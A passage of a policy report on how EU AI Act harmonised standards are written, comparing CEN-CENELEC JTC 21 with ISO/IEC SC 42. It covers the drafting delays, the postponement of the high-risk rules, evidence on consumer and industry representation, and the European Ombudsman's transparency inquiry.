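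JTC 21 relies more on international work for technical subjects. ISO and IEC lead work on the standard for how AI systems log events and another on statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks. This division is sensible because how to record an event or measure an error depends much less on EU law than whose risk counts or when a company must contact an authority.

### Would the international standards have been quicker?

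SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, about two and a half years before EN 18286 came out. CEN and CENELEC had adopted ISO/IEC 23894 by February 2024, while prEN 18228 is forecast for publication on 30 March 2027. The earlier availability of the ISO/IEC standards is an understandable reason to use them. CEN and CENELEC staff members Amirifar and Collot write in *Bridging legislation and innovation* that adopting SC 42's standards keeps the difference between European and international rules small.

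The Commission's 2025 request postponed the deadline to August 2026, the same month in which most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. In the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 told national officials that the delays arose because the subject was technically complex and new, agreement took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. Commission representatives mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

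ANEC (2025) also mentioned technical complexity in its reply to the Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. But it also cited "obfuscation" about what the standards should contain and how to draft them, a lack of understanding, and inefficient management. ANEC takes part in the work, so it is well placed to see such problems, but it did not give examples or say who was responsible.

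Standards written in Europe did not necessarily fit the law either. In late 2025 the Commission reviewed JTC 21's draft on cybersecurity and found that it needed several improvements before it could support the Act. The drafting team had to rewrite much of it. According to ETUC, the risk management draft had drawn more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. That draft reached public enquiry about five months after the team's target date for finishing it.

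Even so, adopting the international standards unchanged would have given companies something to follow earlier, but the Commission would have had no good basis for citing them under Articles 9 and 17. Adding the missing duties to ISO/IEC 42001 could have saved some drafting time. Bisconti and Galisai favour that general approach. They want European standards to import or refer to global clauses where possible and to be precise where EU law adds obligations. For ISO/IEC 23894, however, JTC 21 would have had to replace the definition of risk and turn advice into requirements, which is close to writing a new standard.

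ANEC responded to the argument about speed by saying that the law could apply before the standards were ready. It wrote that harmonised standards are voluntary and so are "not a precondition for legal obligations". It argued that the Act already set out clear duties that companies could act on, that consumers already faced risks, and that postponing the rules would damage the EU's credibility.

ANEC was right about the law, and its point removes much of the pressure to accept an unsuitable standard. But without a harmonised standard, a small provider must work out how to prove compliance itself, including which measure of bias to use. ANEC's claim that the duties were clear is also hard to reconcile with its complaint, made with BEUC a year earlier, that laws such as the AI Act leave too much for standards to decide.

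EU lawmakers did not follow ANEC's advice. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for credit scoring and the other listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

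Consumers must therefore wait longer for the protection that ANEC wanted on time, because European standards have been slow to arrive. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged would probably not have prevented this delay, because neither could be cited for the duties in question and the Commission had also asked for standards in eight other areas.

The next delay could come from prEN 18228, the risk management standard. EN 18286 was cited about three months after publication. If prEN 18228 is published in March 2027 and cited as quickly, providers will have roughly five months to use it before the rules apply to credit scoring. CEN-CENELEC can save time by publishing a delayed standard without a formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, but comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The first version companies use could therefore leave consumer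 groups' objections unanswered.

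## Are consumers under-represented where international AI standards are written?

Consumers are probably under-represented in SC 42, but the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from JTC 21, where many of the same national standards bodies send experts and researchers have at least tried to count them.

### ANEC's argument

ANEC's complaint begins with the national bodies that cast the votes. ANEC set out its reasoning in 2021:

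1. A country's position on a draft should reflect a consensus among everyone with an interest in it, including consumers.
2. In practice, consumer organisations can contribute systematically and effectively in only a small minority of countries. Very few EU governments have the political and financial arrangements to change that.
3. Industry has a direct economic interest in standards, so in the other countries it has almost sole influence over the national position. Often this means multinational companies.
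4. In CEN and CENELEC, the Annex III organisations partly make up for this. ISO and IEC are autonomous, and the duties on inclusiveness in Regulation 1025/2012 do not bind them. The WTO agreement does not make inclusiveness a criterion either.
5. ISO and IEC hold meetings around the world, which makes taking part more expensive for groups with little money. Online meetings reduce the cost but do not remove it.

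ANEC had already proposed a joint action at national level with governments and standards bodies to help all stakeholders take part, but few member states joined.

ANEC's later factsheet, *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*, also describes the influence of "non-democratic countries and powerful global industry voices" as strong. It gives no examples, and two of the three rivals ANEC had named in 2021, the United States and Japan, are democracies. The concern about global companies is easier to test.

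ANEC based its claims about national committees on its own experience and gave no country-by-country figures. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the Regulation offers them some support. It found that Annex III organisations still had difficulty contributing to international standards, and that these organisations thought patchy national participation reduced their impact in Europe. However, this evidence is partly the organisations' own opinion.

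### Who sits in JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended a meeting. Even Commission officials with access to the committee's online platform can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs that person.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, therefore searched online for people who said they worked in JTC 21, particularly on LinkedIn. The results appear in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025):

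| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |
| Total | 143 | 100% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person there. Nearly a quarter worked for US firms, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. All four representatives of Chinese companies came from Huawei.

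This method misses anyone who does not advertise their committee work. Consultants and company staff may have more reason to advertise it because it could impress clients, so the search may have overstated their share.

The European Commission gives a different figure. In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched a questionnaire for the committee's experts. The Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Only two months before the questionnaire, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

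The two results could describe much the same committee. In the online search, 65 of the 143 people (45%) worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent in the questionnaire, that group would have grown to 72, just over half. The Commission did not give the questionnaire's response rate, so it is hard to say which result is more accurate.

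Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so how they are classified matters. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. If so, some participants classified as "independent" represent industry.

ANEC tells civil society groups that industry sends "the vast majority" of the experts drafting AI standards. The online search suggests that industry has a majority, though not a vast one. It does not show how many of the 13 civil society members represented consumers.

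Attendance at the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 does not settle whether consumers are under-represented. ETUC reported about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, plus observers from Japan and Canada. ANEC attended, as did ETUC, Small Business Standards (SBS, which represents small firms) and non-profit groups such as Equinet, the network of equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights. But ETUC did not report how many people each of them sent, and a company with offices in several countries could have had several people there.

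### Why numbers matter in a committee that works by consensus

For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they work. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money, and many were frustrated with the process. Gornet also concluded that large multinationals are over-represented in the European standards bodies and have significant influence there.

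Members of a team can follow several working groups at once and prepare text before a meeting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can offer it as a first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes.

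Large companies can also join national bodies in every country where they have a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until others learned that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, saw experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. These are anecdotes, some from industry's critics, but they show how a company can have more influence than its share of the seats suggests.

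None of this research covered SC 42. European consumers may well be less well represented there than in JTC 21, because the European delegations come from the same national bodies and Annex III rights do not apply. Some delegations from outside Europe might include more consumer experts than the European ones, but counts from JTC 21 cannot show whether they do.

### How consumers can reach SC 42

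ISO has a consumer policy committee, COPOLCO, which advises it on consumer matters and encourages consumers to take part in its work. But COPOLCO does not draft or vote on AI standards, so it can help consumers mainly by raising problems early and training people to join the committees that do.

ANEC also has liaison status with ISO, which allows an outside organisation to contribute without voting. But ISO grants this status separately for each committee, so a liaison with another committee does not put a consumer expert in SC 42.

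Consumer groups can take part in international standards work most directly through a national committee. ANEC itself recommends this to civil society groups, noting that members may be able to take part in both international and European work, in their own language. This weakens any claim that ISO and IEC shut consumers out. But a group usually has to pay a membership fee, find someone with the right expertise and repeat the effort in every country it wants to influence.

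A Spanish consumer group, for example, might want a standard to require separate error rates for loan applicants who recently moved to the country. To get this into an SC 42 text, it would have to join the Spanish committee, win over the other members and rely on Spain's delegation to persuade countries around the world. In JTC 21 it could take the same route, but ANEC's expert could also propose the wording directly to the drafters.

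When CEN and CENELEC adopt a finished SC 42 standard, ANEC can use its rights only after SC 42 has made its compromises. ANEC can then object to the adoption or ask for European modifications. Its argument about participation is therefore strongest for standards that Europe adopts unchanged, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### Does JTC 21 do any better?

Consumers have a stronger position in JTC 21, mainly because ANEC can be present while the experts write the standards. According to the European Commission, ANEC has experts in all the working groups and recently became co-chair, with ETUC, of the task group on inclusiveness. SBS leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

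Much of this depends on EU money. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, which has to cover every subject ANEC works on, from toys to AI.

But national bodies still vote in JTC 21, so ANEC's point about industry's influence over them applies there as much as in SC 42. Global companies also take part in JTC 21. One of its experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had been the only European in the room at some meetings. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said global players want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. If he is right, weak consumer representation in JTC 21 also makes it easier for SC 42's texts to become European standards.

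The Commission argues that AI standards need people who know how to build AI, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also says that civil society is better represented in this work than in work on other safety laws. These arguments are reasonable. A committee without developers could easily write tests that nobody can carry out. That is a reason to include many industry experts, but it does not explain why they should be able to keep their employers or clients secret.

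### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained about secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September into the Commission's handling of the AI Act standards. The inquiry did not examine SC 42.

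The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the campaign group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho asked how this was consistent with the *James Elliott* judgment, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail. The Commission accepted in its February 2026 reply that it had to monitor the process and check the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21.

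The Commission refused to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but a weak reason not to require disclosure, since a company's expert could name their employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. It also said it must refuse access to preparatory documents to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

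Anjinho was not satisfied on this point. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but had not decided whether the same could apply to minutes or lists of participants.

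The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

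The Ombudsman's decision is a partial success for the campaign group. She cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the decision does not establish whether consumers have enough influence. The lists of participating stakeholders in the Commission's proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 could do more to answer that question, if lawmakers keep them.

### What ANEC wants, and what it has done

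ANEC mainly wants money for participation. In 2021 it asked governments to fund participation at national level and the EU to keep supporting the Annex III organisations. It also wanted public funding for societal groups to take part in writing the international standards Europe needs, as the StandICT.eu project already provided for digital standards. Finally, it wanted the EU to judge inclusiveness by results as well as effort, which would require much better data on who takes part than CEN and CENELEC now publish.

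ANEC also seeks automatic seats for Annex III organisations on the international committee when ISO or IEC leads work intended for Europe. This would let a consumer expert propose changes before the text was final. However, ISO and IEC would have to agree, and the seats would not help with standards that SC 42 develops on its own and Europe adopts later.

In the meantime, ANEC has trained more people to take part. The nine members of its 2025 task force came from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. They met in Brussels that April for training and talks with the Commission's AI Office and CEN-CENELEC's management centre, then followed the AI standards at national and European level. Some of these experts could also become useful in SC 42, since national committees can contribute to its work. But they come from only eight of the 34 countries in CEN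 and CENELEC, and each expert still has to persuade a national committee.

In October 2025 ANEC ran a training session for civil society on fundamental rights and the AI Act standards. As part of the same project, it produced a checklist for commenting on draft standards at public enquiry. This should help organisations that know a lot about discrimination but little about standards. The enquiry on EN 18286 was open until January 2026, so they had an early chance to apply the training.

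A checklist for the enquiry stage cannot replace an expert who is present while the committee writes the draft. ANEC paid for the task force with a private grant from the European AI & Society Fund and planned to keep it active through 2025. CEN typically takes 24 to 30 months to produce a standard.
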